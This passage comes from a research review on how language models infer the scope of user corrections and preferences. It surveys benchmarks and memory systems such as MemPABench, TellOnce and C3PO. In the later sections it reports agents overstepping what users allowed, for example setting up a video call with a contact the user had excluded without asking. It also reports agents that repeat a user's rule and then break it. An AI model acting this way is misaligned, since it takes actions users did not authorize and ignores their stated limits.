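After one correction, the probability that "commence" should change is 0.24 for the illustrator and 0.90 for the proofreader. After three corrections, another inflated verb such as "endeavour" should change for both, and the two cases differ on phrases like "in the event of". The right inference therefore depends on why the user made the correction, and the message "change 'utilize' to 'use'" does not include the reason.

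Under this uncertainty, two easily confused strategies also lead to different behavior. Suppose that, after the first correction, the two kinds of user are equally probable. Averaging their posteriors gives about 0.43 for the single word, 0.41 for inflated verbs and 0.16 for formal wording. A model that acts on the most likely category, which is the single word, will keep "commence", but a model that averages over hypotheses will change it, because the two categories that contain "commence" total 0.57. An observer would classify the first model as instance-level and the second as category-level, even though both inferred the same thing from the correction.

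The illustrator's result also depends on the example being picked at random. People who want to illustrate a category usually choose a typical member, and "utilize" is a typical inflated verb. If an illustrator of that category would choose "utilize" half the time instead of one time in 20, the posterior for inflated verbs rises from 0.23 to about 0.75. A single well-chosen example can therefore be stronger evidence for a category than the size principle suggests.

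The wording a user leaves unchanged is also evidence. Suppose the draft also contained "commence", and the proofreader, who catches 80% of the wording they dislike, didn't change it. If either of the two broader readings were right, the proofreader would have had only a 0.2 chance of missing it, so the combined probability of those readings falls from 0.90 to about 0.64. An illustrator leaving "commence" unchanged is much weaker evidence, because an illustrator doesn't intend to mark every case.

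### Language models in the number game

Most direct tests of this kind of inference in language models use the number game, a psychology experiment from the 1990s. A computer program follows a hidden rule and produces a few numbers between 1 and 100. The player judges which other numbers it would produce. The numbers 2, 16 and 4, for example, are all even and all powers of two. The range contains 50 even numbers but only seven powers of two, so with equal priors the size principle favours powers of two by about 364 to 1.

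Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave this game to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 146 sets of one to four numbers, each set fitting at least two of 33 rules, and compared the models' answers with people's answers from earlier research. They also built a version with 500 cities and 18 categories, in which Frankfurt and Marseille could be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere. They mainly tested whether a model's yes-or-no answers would move towards the smallest fitting category as it saw more examples.

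With a plain prompt, the models mostly didn't infer the underlying category. They accepted far too many numbers, with Llama-3-8B accepting 85%, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved only slightly with three or four examples.

The researchers then added the relevant properties to the prompt. For example, before asking whether a program that produced 64 and 96 would also produce 49, they listed properties of each number, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With this help, most of the models began to favour the smallest category as the examples accumulated, and GPT-4o's answers in the number game closely matched those of people. Showing GPT-4o two worked examples that reasoned from a shared property had a similar effect. The smaller models improved less consistently.

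When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether numbers had particular properties, it scored 0.98 out of 1. It could identify 64 as a power of two but did not use that fact until something in the prompt brought it up. Besides supplying the fact, the list of properties narrowed the countless possible rules to a few and showed which of them the new number satisfied. The result is best read as evidence that GPT-4o could weigh categories once they were in its input.

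An earlier system, described in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023), divided the work similarly. A language model proposed rules in words, such as "powers of two", and translated each one into code that could check which numbers it covered. The system then used Bayes' rule to weight each proposal by its prior and likelihood. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior fitted to human answers, it closely predicted the average judgement of eight people. GPT-4's direct judgements were quite unlike theirs. Ellis points out that this doesn't make GPT-4 wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. A correction is different because the user meant something by it, so an interpretation of it can be wrong.

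The other direct test found the opposite mistake. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) asked o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, about every number from 1 to 100 for each of 255 sets of examples, and repeated this ten times. After a single example such as 15, people thought some nearby numbers and some multiples of five might also fit, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. The model began to find rules with two examples, and with four its answers matched a Bayesian model's predictions about as closely as people's did.

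Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best described each group. They measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Mismatch with people | Mismatch with o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
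| Only the likeliest category, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No priors, only the category that best predicts the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that came closest to o1-mini ignores priors and picks the category that makes the examples most probable. Given only the number 15, that category is 15 itself. Given a correction of "utilize", it is the single word "utilize", because a likelihood of 1 is higher than 1/20 or 1/200 and the priors don't count. This offers another explanation for instance-level generalization. A model that changes only the corrected word may still be inferring a category, but giving too little weight to what users usually mean. The explanation is tentative because a mismatch of 0.42 is still large.

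The results for people are awkward for the Bayesian account. Removing the size principle from the model hardly affected how well it described people, while removing the averaging or the priors made the description much worse. At least in this game, people seem to rely more on their expectations and on keeping several possibilities open than on noticing coincidences.

In these two studies, Llama-3-8B generalized far too broadly and o1-mini too narrowly, and the category view alone predicts neither result. But all of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and both studies mostly asked for just a yes or no. Newer reasoning models are much better at finding a rule from several examples. They may still misjudge how broadly to generalize from a single example, because that depends more on priors than on reasoning.

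### Examples that fit more than one feature

Two older studies examined those priors more directly by giving models examples that two different features explained equally well. The feature a model then relied on was the one its priors favoured.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which features two versions of GPT-3 used when their examples were ambiguous. Each prompt contained sixteen labelled texts. In one set-up, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the opinion or the subject. The models then labelled texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions strongly favoured the opinion. They also favoured it over shallower features, such as the review's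 length or a final exclamation mark.

On tasks that involved pairs of texts, such as answering a question about a passage, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features like shared words, whereas the version trained to follow instructions used the feature the task was about. Training can evidently change which category a model tends to use when the examples fit more than one.

The researchers also tried to steer the instruction-trained version towards the less obvious feature, which it followed only 30.5% of the time on average. Mixing in examples that settled which feature was intended added 21 percentage points. An instruction that named the feature added 24, and a short explanation after each example added 34. By analogy, a user who adds "it sounds stiff" to a correction may achieve more than one who corrects another word. But when the model's original preference was strong, as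 with opinion in reviews, none of these methods reliably overcame it.

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) compared how well models and people work out which of two features determines a sentence's label. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The models and the human participants labelled up to 20 sentences in a row and saw the right answer after each one, which gradually made the intended feature clear. The best models, which combined large scale with training on human feedback, did better than the people. Neither scale nor feedback training was enough alone. Every model still did considerably worse than an ideal learner that identifies the feature as soon as the examples allow it.

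In one part of the study, participants saw only two examples and an instruction that didn't name the feature. This should have left them guessing, but they got every answer right when the intended feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. Participants apparently found negation the obvious thing to label, and the models lacked that prior. A mismatch like this could easily affect corrections. A user who thinks "utilize" obviously stands for pompous writing will be disappointed by a model with different priors, even if the model reasons perfectly from them.

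### From positive examples to a correction

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that give the learner positive examples, often several, whereas a correction usually supplies a single rejected word. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest treating a negative example as a strict constraint, so that any category containing it gets a likelihood of zero. If the category is wording the user accepts, "utilize" is a negative example. It rules out every version of that category that includes "utilize" but doesn't distinguish between the rest, so the choice among them depends on the priors. But we can equally well treat "utilize" as a positive example of wording the user rejects, and then the size principle may apply. The right treatment again depends on whether the user meant the word as an example of a broader problem or was only correcting that word.

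The replacement points to formality as the problem, which helps the model pick the right kind of category. It doesn't show how broad the category is, because a user who dislikes only "utilize", one who dislikes inflated verbs and one who dislikes all formal wording would all write "use". In the worked example, the replacement would therefore leave every posterior unchanged.

A correction with a replacement also gives one example from each of two categories, unwanted wording and preferred wording. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of sorting items into categories and of generalizing from examples make qualitatively different predictions. So even for people, results from one-category tasks like the number game may not carry over to a choice between "commence" and "begin".

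Players of the number game are also told that the examples come from a program that follows a rule. A model that reads a correction has to infer from the conversation whether the correction follows a rule. The category view makes a prediction here that the similarity view does not. Suppose one user corrects "utilize" in a draft where it is the only inflated verb. Another user makes the same correction but leaves "commence", "endeavour" and "facilitate" unchanged in the same draft. "Utilize" is equally similar to "commence" in both cases. A model that infers categories as the Bayesian account describes should be more likely to write "begin" instead of "commence" for the first user than for the second, unless there are signs that the second user was only giving an example.

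## The view that one correction leaves its scope open

Two users might send the same correction of "utilize" in otherwise identical conversations, one because they want plain verbs throughout and the other because they dislike only that word. Whatever the model then does with "commence" will be wrong for one of them. On this view, wider generalization is not better in itself, and a model that leaves "commence" alone hasn't necessarily failed.

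The category view's worked example supports this, because the most likely reading of the proofreader's single correction, that it covered inflated verbs, had a probability of only 0.6. Even if that figure were exactly right for a model's users, a model that acted on this reading would get the scope wrong for four users in ten. Better reasoning wouldn't lower that error rate, because only the users know what they meant.

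One could reply that human editors face the same problem and mostly cope by looking at the rest of the draft, the audience and what the client said earlier. This context usually leaves less doubt about the scope than the correction alone. So the disagreement is partly about how often real conversations leave the scope in doubt, which nobody has measured well. Existing studies can also test the view. If models misapply corrections because users leave the scope open, most of the mistakes should disappear when users state it.

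### Items, situations and time

Most of the examples so far have concerned which words a correction covers. A scope also has limits in the situations or people it covers and in how long it lasts:

| Boundary | Narrow reading of the correction | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Items | "Utilize" alone | All formal wording |
| Situations and people | This report, for this client | Everything the user writes, for anyone |
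| Time | The page the model has already written | Every later page as well |

A user can separately set what a correction covers and where and how long it applies. "Never write 'utilize' again" covers one word indefinitely, while "this page is too stiff, but the others are fine" covers many possible wordings on a single page. A model can therefore change the right words but apply the correction to the wrong client or stop applying it too early.

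*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the time boundary. Two leading commercial models had each written a long explanation of why a statement about the price of a pencil followed from a calculation. When the user typed "be concise", one model wrote a shorter explanation, while the other promised to keep its responses concise and left the long explanation as it was. Klissarov and colleagues count the second response as a failure and use the exchange to argue for training models on feedback over several turns.

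They are probably right about what this user wanted, since the user could only have been complaining about the long explanation. But the model that made the promise treated the message as a setting for later answers, a reading that would have been correct at the start of a conversation. The two readings are compatible, and a good response would probably shorten the explanation and keep later ones short. The exchange ends before either model's next answer, so we don't know whether the model that shortened its explanation stayed brief or whether the other kept its promise.

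### Over-generalization in an early model

Stephan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model applies feedback only where it is meant to apply. They wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write another 50, each meant for only some contexts, such as an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. They then tested Mistral-7B on prompts within the feedback's scope, prompts just outside it and unrelated prompts.

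For each prompt, the researchers compared the model's new answer with the answer it gave before it received the feedback. The score s was 1 if only the new answer followed the feedback, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if both or neither did. Simple rules could assign this score for 14 pieces of feedback, on matters such as length. For the others, GPT-4 chose a value between −1 and 1. Three summary scores follow:

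- Adherence: S_in = the average of s over in-scope prompts
- Unwanted change: S_out = the average of |s| over near-scope and unrelated prompts
- Overall: S_overall = (S_in + (1 − S_out)) ÷ 2

The absolute value in S_out means that a change in either direction counts against the model. The researchers averaged each score over the 100 pieces of feedback:

| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
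|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| The same, plus examples of unchanged behaviour | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Training to prefer revised answers to the originals | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

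The overall scores are less impressive than they look. A model that ignored all feedback would score 0 for both adherence and unwanted change, which gives 0.5 overall. A model that applied every piece of feedback everywhere could score 1 on both, and would also get 0.5. Prompting scored 0.587, only slightly better than either, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. When the model first reasoned about relevance, unwanted change halved, but adherence fell by about 40%. The model became less likely to apply the feedback anywhere, and hardly any better at telling where it belonged.

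C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues proposed, did better. GPT-4 reads the feedback, lists the kinds of prompt to which it might apply, and writes in-scope and near-scope prompts of each kind. Unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset. The original model answers them all, and then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour:

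L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

The DPO term (direct preference optimization) works on pairs of answers to the same in-scope prompt. If y⁺ is the revised answer, y⁻ the original one, π₀ the model before training and π the model during training, the term for a prompt x is

−log σ( log [π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as training makes the revised answer more probable and the original less so. The two SFT terms (supervised fine-tuning) do the opposite job. They shrink as the model becomes more likely to repeat its original answers to unrelated and near-scope prompts, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much this counts. In the Python example, the first term teaches the model to give bare code for a queue class, and the last teaches it to keep answering a question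 about C++ libraries as it did before.

Without these reminders of what to leave alone, C3PO reduces to training the model to prefer revised answers, a method that had the worst scores in the table. Adding the reminders cut unwanted change from 0.517 to 0.150 and, more surprisingly, raised adherence from 0.326 to 0.563.

The experiment supports the open-scope view less strongly than it seems. Feedback such as the Python instruction specifies its own scope, so the model's mistakes can't all come from missing information. C3PO doesn't recover missing information either, because GPT-4 decides which prompts count as near-scope. If a user changed "utilize" to "use", GPT-4 would have to guess whether "commence" should change too, and C3PO would then train the model on that guess. The results also come from a small model released in 2023, and newer models may do considerably better.

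### When models have to infer the scope

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Why Bother Me Again?* whether newer models can work out the boundary between situations from a user's reactions. In their benchmark, MemPABench, an assistant works for four simulated users, with 99 sessions per user over four months. The users have 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as how much it should explain and when it should ask before acting. Each preference has one setting for work and one for private life. The users never state these settings and reveal them only by reacting to what the assistant does, much as a real user does with a correction.

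Across the four users, 18 of the 56 preferences had different settings in the two contexts. The assistant got credit for one of these only if it chose correctly in both. With no memory of earlier sessions, it did so 21.8% of the time on average over four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol. That is about how often two independent random guesses would both be right, since random choice was right 45.2% of the time over all settings.

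The researchers then gave the assistant a file of notes on earlier sessions, which it read in full. The notes improved its choices overall, from 49.6% to 59.2% correct, but its score on the preferences that differed between contexts fell to 14.4%. In 26.9% of these cases, the assistant applied the right setting for one context to the other. One user, for example, asked in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The notes recorded this as a general rule and a later correction from a work session only as a narrow exception. Three of the four models then still handled one task at a time at work, where the user wanted related tasks organized together.

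The fall from 21.8% to 14.4% is small, about five of the 72 combinations of preference and model. It matters more that months of reactions didn't improve the score at all. Three other memory systems, which search stored text for passages related to the current message, scored between 19.9% and 22.2%. Li and colleagues found a usable preference in the assistant's input in only 7 of 334 cases under these systems, so the assistant usually had nothing to generalize from. With the file, the problem was more often that the preference lacked its proper limits.

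When the researchers instead put the correct setting for the current context into the prompt, the models chose correctly in both contexts 99.5% of the time. This fits the open-scope view, because almost all the mistakes disappeared once the models had the missing information. But it is a lenient test of that view, because a model given the correct setting no longer has to judge where a preference applies.

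Models do better when common sense shows where a preference stops applying. One task in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a conversation of about ten turns in which a user expresses a preference, followed by a question that brings in a different person, audience or constraint. For example, a user who normally takes the cheapest transport asks about a trip with tired parents, one of whom has knee pain, and the model should suggest a direct or accessible route. With the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79.0% of such questions correctly and wrongly followed the old preference in 17.0%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, answered 70.0% correctly and wrongly followed the old preference in 24.7%.

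A model can use general knowledge about knees to limit a preference for cheap travel, but it needs information about a particular user to know that they want one task at a time at home and several at work. A correction of "utilize" may require both. Most people would expect the model to leave quotations alone, but whether the correction also covers private emails depends on the user.

How a program stores the preference also matters. Xiang and colleagues replaced the full conversation with the output of seven memory systems. With one system, Qwen3-8B wrongly followed the old preference in 57.0% of answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate varied less, from 15.0% to 21.7% across all seven. Its accuracy fell to 28.0% with a system called Mem0, but it wrongly followed the preference in only 21.0% of those answers, so a low score on a test of scope doesn't always mean that the model over-generalized.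 Most of its mistakes with Mem0 had some other cause, possibly that the stored notes had lost details needed for the answer.

### When users state the scope

If missing information were the whole problem, stating the scope plainly should solve it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, using standing arrangements between a user and an assistant. In one of their 160 scenarios, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free, and the user agrees, but only for friends from a painting class. Months later, one of these friends sends an invitation, and the assistant should accept it. In a separate test with the same history, a colleague sends the invitation, and the assistant should ask first.

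The researchers gave credit only for getting both cases right, so an assistant that always acted or always asked would score zero. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash, each with several memory systems and with the complete conversation history. DeepSeek-Flash with the complete history scored highest, at 0.43. Also with the complete history, Qwen scored 0.30, GPT 0.07 and Gemini 0.05.

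Because of the paired scoring, these figures include some assistants that were too cautious to act on the arrangement at all. But over-generalization did occur. In one scenario, the assistant suggested turning on video for future calls, and the user replied, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." With the complete history in the prompt, all four models set up a video call with Leah, and three also set one up with Priya, the user's editor, without asking. DeepSeek-Flash mentioned the restriction but set up the video call with Priya anyway.

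An accepted proposal is not a correction, and a model can easily overlook one sentence in a long history. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, removed most of this difficulty. They trained a model to turn a user's history into short records, each with a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and whether it still holds. The record of an oat milk order might have the scope "this delivery only". The assistant sees these records and the new request but not the original history.

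To test the scope field, the researchers wrote histories on ten topics in which a preference applied either always or only when the user was with their partner. They then asked about an occasion when the user was with the partner or alone. Qwen3.5-397B answered every question correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did too, except when the preference applied only with the partner and the user was alone, where it was right in two cases out of ten. The records stated the condition in all ten cases, so DeepSeek had the necessary information. When the records were plain sentences without a scope field, Qwen was right in seven of these ten cases.

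Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but the difference between ten and two is hard to attribute to chance. The same information was enough for one model but mostly didn't help another, so open scope can't explain all of the observed over-generalization. It explains the failures on MemPABench better than the call with Priya, where the user had stated the scope in five words. But most of the models that failed with stated scopes were the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and these studies don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes.

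### What could settle the scope

Users can clarify a correction's scope with a single word, but usually in only one respect. "Always write 'use' instead of 'utilize'" extends the correction to later writing but leaves it unclear whether similar words, such as "commence", are covered. "Here" limits the correction to one place, but that could be the sentence, the section or the whole report. "Never use words like this in client reports" is clearer about both the words and the documents it covers, but it is nearly an explicit rule.

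A reason can convey more in fewer words, because the model can check whether it applies to each new case. "It sounds stiff" extends the correction to "commence". "The readers are twelve years old" extends it to long sentences, but suggests that it should stop when the user writes for adults. "My manager hates that word" limits it to one word and one reader. A reason can also extend a correction too far, for example to a quotation that sounds stiff but should keep its wording. Si and colleagues found that explanations steered GPT-3 towards an intended feature better than additional examples did, but none of the four 2026 benchmarks and probes compares corrections with and without a reason, so the benefit for scope remains a guess.

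An example of what to leave alone gives information that another correction can't. In the proofreader's case, suppose the user adds, "but 'in the event of' is fine." That rules out a dislike of all formal wording and leaves a dislike of the single word, at 0.1, or of inflated verbs, at 0.6. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.14 and 0.86. A second correction, of "commence", would instead have ruled out the single word and left formal wording possible. The extra correction sets a lower limit on the scope, and the exception sets an upper limit. Near-scope prompts set the upper limit in C3PO, though Stephan and colleagues used them in training and did not test such examples in the prompt.

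A record with an explicit scope may help if a program also checks it before the assistant acts. Chen and colleagues built a ledger that stores each arrangement, its limits, and whether the user accepted it. They compared a system using the ledger with one that had the same rules and access to the original conversation but no ledger. With one memory system, the ledger raised DeepSeek-Flash's score for respecting scope from 0.37 to 0.57. It made no significant difference for Qwen.

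General warnings are a poor substitute for information about the scope. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use preferences only when they were relevant and appropriate. With the full conversation in the prompt, this greatly improved its answers where a preference conflicted with evidence. But when the model should have used the preference, its accuracy fell by 13 to 21 percentage points, depending on the memory system. Something similar happened to Mistral-7B when it reasoned about relevance first. Asking the model "Are you sure?" after it answered mostly made its answers worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

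### Asking and guessing

The surest way to learn what a user meant is to ask, for example, "Should I replace similar words too?" But asking after every correction would soon irritate users more than the mistakes it prevents. Li and colleagues treat needless questions and confirmations as a burden on the user, even when the assistant completes the task.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the model's best guess is to be wrong (p), how much each resulting mistake costs (L), how many such mistakes would follow (n) and how much the question costs (c). Roughly, the model should ask when

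p × n × L > c

In the earlier example of the proofreader's correction, the best guess has a 0.4 chance of being wrong. Suppose answering a question takes the user as much effort as fixing two words. If a wrong guess would lead to three unwanted words, guessing leaves the user 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 words to fix on average, which is less effort than answering. If it would lead to 20, the average is 8, and the model should ask.

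Users usually won't wait for the twentieth mistake, though. Someone who sees "commence" on the next page can correct it at once, which keeps n small. Asking is more valuable when users are unlikely to notice a mistake or can't undo it. If the model leaves a similar word unchanged, the user can still find it on the page, but if it silently rewords a quotation, the user may not notice until the person quoted complains. An invitation that an assistant has already accepted is even harder to take back. Over-generalizing can therefore do more harm than under-generalizing, even when it happens less often.

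The evidence suggests that current models ask too few questions when it matters. In the out-of-scope tests by Chen and colleagues, models often acted when they should have asked. On MemPABench, Li and colleagues told the assistant explicitly that a user wanted it to ask for missing information, but it still tended to ask too few questions and fill the gaps with assumptions. Neither study measured how much asking about the scope of a correction would improve later work, or how many such questions users would tolerate.

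A model can also make its best guess and disclose it: "I've also changed 'commence' to 'begin'. Tell me if you'd rather keep it." This interrupts the user's work less than asking first, and it makes over-generalization easy to notice. It suits drafts better than invitations, because a draft is easy to change back. Two people independently judged what the assistant should do in the scenarios by Chen and colleagues, and they agreed with the intended action 88% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about whether an assistant may act without confirmation if it says what it has assumed.

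## The view that models understand corrections but fail to act on them

When DeepSeek-Flash set up the unwanted video call with Priya, it also mentioned that the user wanted video only with Leah. Without that remark, we might have concluded that it had missed the restriction. On this view, a model that writes "commence" after being corrected for writing "utilize" may also know what the user wants but fail to act on it.

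The main argument for this view is that models also break rules that users state explicitly. A model that has read "Prefer plain verbs to inflated ones" hardly needs to infer anything about "commence", but it may still write the word. If it uses the word as often as a model that saw only the correction of "utilize", poor inference can't explain the mistake. A repeated mistake is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to infer the category, unless we know how often the same model breaks the stated rule.

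The view combines two claims, that the model understood the correction and that it didn't act on it, and most of the relevant studies test only the second. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested both, though in a setting without corrections. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, had to choose repeatedly between actions whose rewards it didn't know. Each time, it calculated a score for each action from the results so far and then picked one. The scores showed whether the model knew which action was best, so the study could check whether it then chose that action. The study describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. The models in *MIRAGE* often showed the opposite gap, predicting new cases correctly without being able to state the rule.

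### Breaking rules that are already in the prompt

In *TellOnce* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested whether coding agents follow a user's preferences when the prompt contains them. They examined 32 transcripts, each roughly a million tokens long, of one user's work with coding agents over about two months, and found 142 cases in which an agent violated a correction the user had made. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks with 29 checks covering file cleanup, ways of working and style, and drew the stored preferences from the other 123.

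In one case, the user had complained that the agent had left debug files behind again and should clean them up before stopping. A test task of this kind asks for some coding work and doesn't mention the files. The agent passes the check only if it actually removes them. Zhou and colleagues ran the tasks on six models and varied what the agents had to go on:

| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences followed |
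|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks on its work | 70.1% |

The agents broke 68.4% of the preferences with no rules in the prompt and 45.0% with every rule included. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules made no real difference, so the agents probably weren't just overlooking rules in a long list. Zhou and colleagues call this an access-compliance gap, because the agents had access to the preferences but often didn't comply with them. The result for Mem0 is weaker evidence of such a gap, since an agent can't follow a preference that the memory system failed to retrieve.

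In some failures, agents seemed to understand a correction but not act on it. They acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then delivered work that broke it. In other cases, they recognized the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was.

The 45% figure is probably too high for ordinary preferences, because the preferences tested all came from one user, and Zhou and colleagues chose ones that had caused trouble more than once. The agents also read rules that people had written, so the test measures how often they failed to follow a rule, not whether they could have inferred it from a complaint about debug files.

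### Turning corrections into checks

TellOnce is also the name of the system that Zhou and colleagues built to close this gap. It runs alongside the agent without changing the agent's weights. A separate model checks each user message for requirements that apply to later tasks. "Refactor this file" is only a request, and "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary limit. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. The model uses the recent conversation to identify what a correction refers to, but it must support every rule with the user's own words. It then adds the rule to the library or revises an existing rule.

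Next, the system tries to write a check for the rule. The check specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. A short program can check a word limit, but a language model has to judge whether a comment still explains the reason for a workaround. The system tries each check on three to nine invented cases, and a separate call to the model labels the same cases without seeing the expected answers. If the check's results, the labels and the expected answers don't all match, the system revises the check, up to three times. If a rule is clear but has no reliable check, the system still adds it to the agent's prompt as guidance.

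In later tasks, the system selects the relevant rules and shows them to the agent. The system can also check a proposed action, a finished file or a draft reply. If it finds a violation, it can block the action or prompt the agent to revise.

This design largely avoids having to infer a category. If a user wrote only "change 'utilize' to 'use'", TellOnce would probably store nothing, because it creates no lasting rule when it can't determine a correction's scope.

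Zhou and colleagues tested the system on ClawArena, where an agent works with files and information that change over time, and on travel-planning tasks from a benchmark called MemoryArena. Three simulated users with hidden preferences corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. These are the percentages of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference:

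| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

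PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems at preventing violations, but TellOnce did better than PGMem in every row. The agents' task scores stayed about the same.

The column for rules as text shows how much of the problem was a failure to act. In travel planning, the rules alone removed about three quarters of the two GPT models' violations and the checks removed few more, so those agents had mostly lacked information. On ClawArena, about half of the GPT models' violations and 86% of Haiku's remained after the rules were added. The checks then removed another 15 to 16 percentage points for each model. The agents could therefore follow at least some of the rules they had broken, as the view predicts. But a failed check is a new message about a specific mistake, so responding to it is closer to acting on a second correction than on the first.

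Violation rates on ClawArena remained high even with the full system, ranging from 34.7% to 68.8%, partly because one broken preference was enough to count against a question. The stored rules were also imperfect. In a separate test, two judges agreed that the system had captured the user's requirement faithfully in 105 of 120 cases. Many rules can't be checked. In another test, the system correctly declined to write checks for 19 of 31 rules because the available evidence couldn't show whether the agent had complied. As the library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules that the system selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. The remaining violations therefore include both failures to act on rules and cases where the rule was wrong or never reached the agent.

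Feedback about the quality of the work carried over less than feedback about the user's preferences. After learning from 60 coding tasks in *SWE-Together*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 on its first delivery in new tasks, compared with 37.0 without the stored feedback. For Luna, the scores were 38.2 and 36.4.

### Retrying the same task

Other studies test only whether a model can use feedback on an answer to fix that same answer. This should be the easiest case, because the model doesn't have to decide where else the correction applies.

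In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the feedback as good as they could. When a model failed to solve a problem, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without giving the answer away. The model could then revise its answer up to ten times, with all the earlier attempts and feedback in its input. The models tested included Claude 3.7 and three Llama models, and the nine tasks covered mathematics, science and general knowledge.

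Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score a model would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15 to 25 percentage points short. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

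The researchers looked for a cause of this resistance to correction but mostly ruled out candidates. Models weren't more resistant when they were more confident in their first answer, when the topic was more familiar or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried improved accuracy, but it stayed below the target.

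Some of this "resistance" may be inability. A student may fully accept that the third step of a proof is wrong and still be unable to fix it. No model scored above 20% on one of the tasks, multiplication under unfamiliar rules. These results show that models fail to use feedback on hard problems, but a model that can't fix a difficult calculation may have no trouble replacing the word "commence".

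*Feedback Friction* tested models from early 2025 or earlier. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 newer models on seven benchmarks. Its measure, also called Seq@K, is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The paper compared this with Pass@K, which allows the same number of attempts without feedback. With the first attempt set aside, a model's gain from feedback had almost no correlation (−0.08) with its gain from extra independent attempts. The ability to use feedback therefore seems partly separate from the ability to do the task.

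Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 842 revisions from four of the benchmarks. It rated 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its previous answer unchanged in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Other revisions fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

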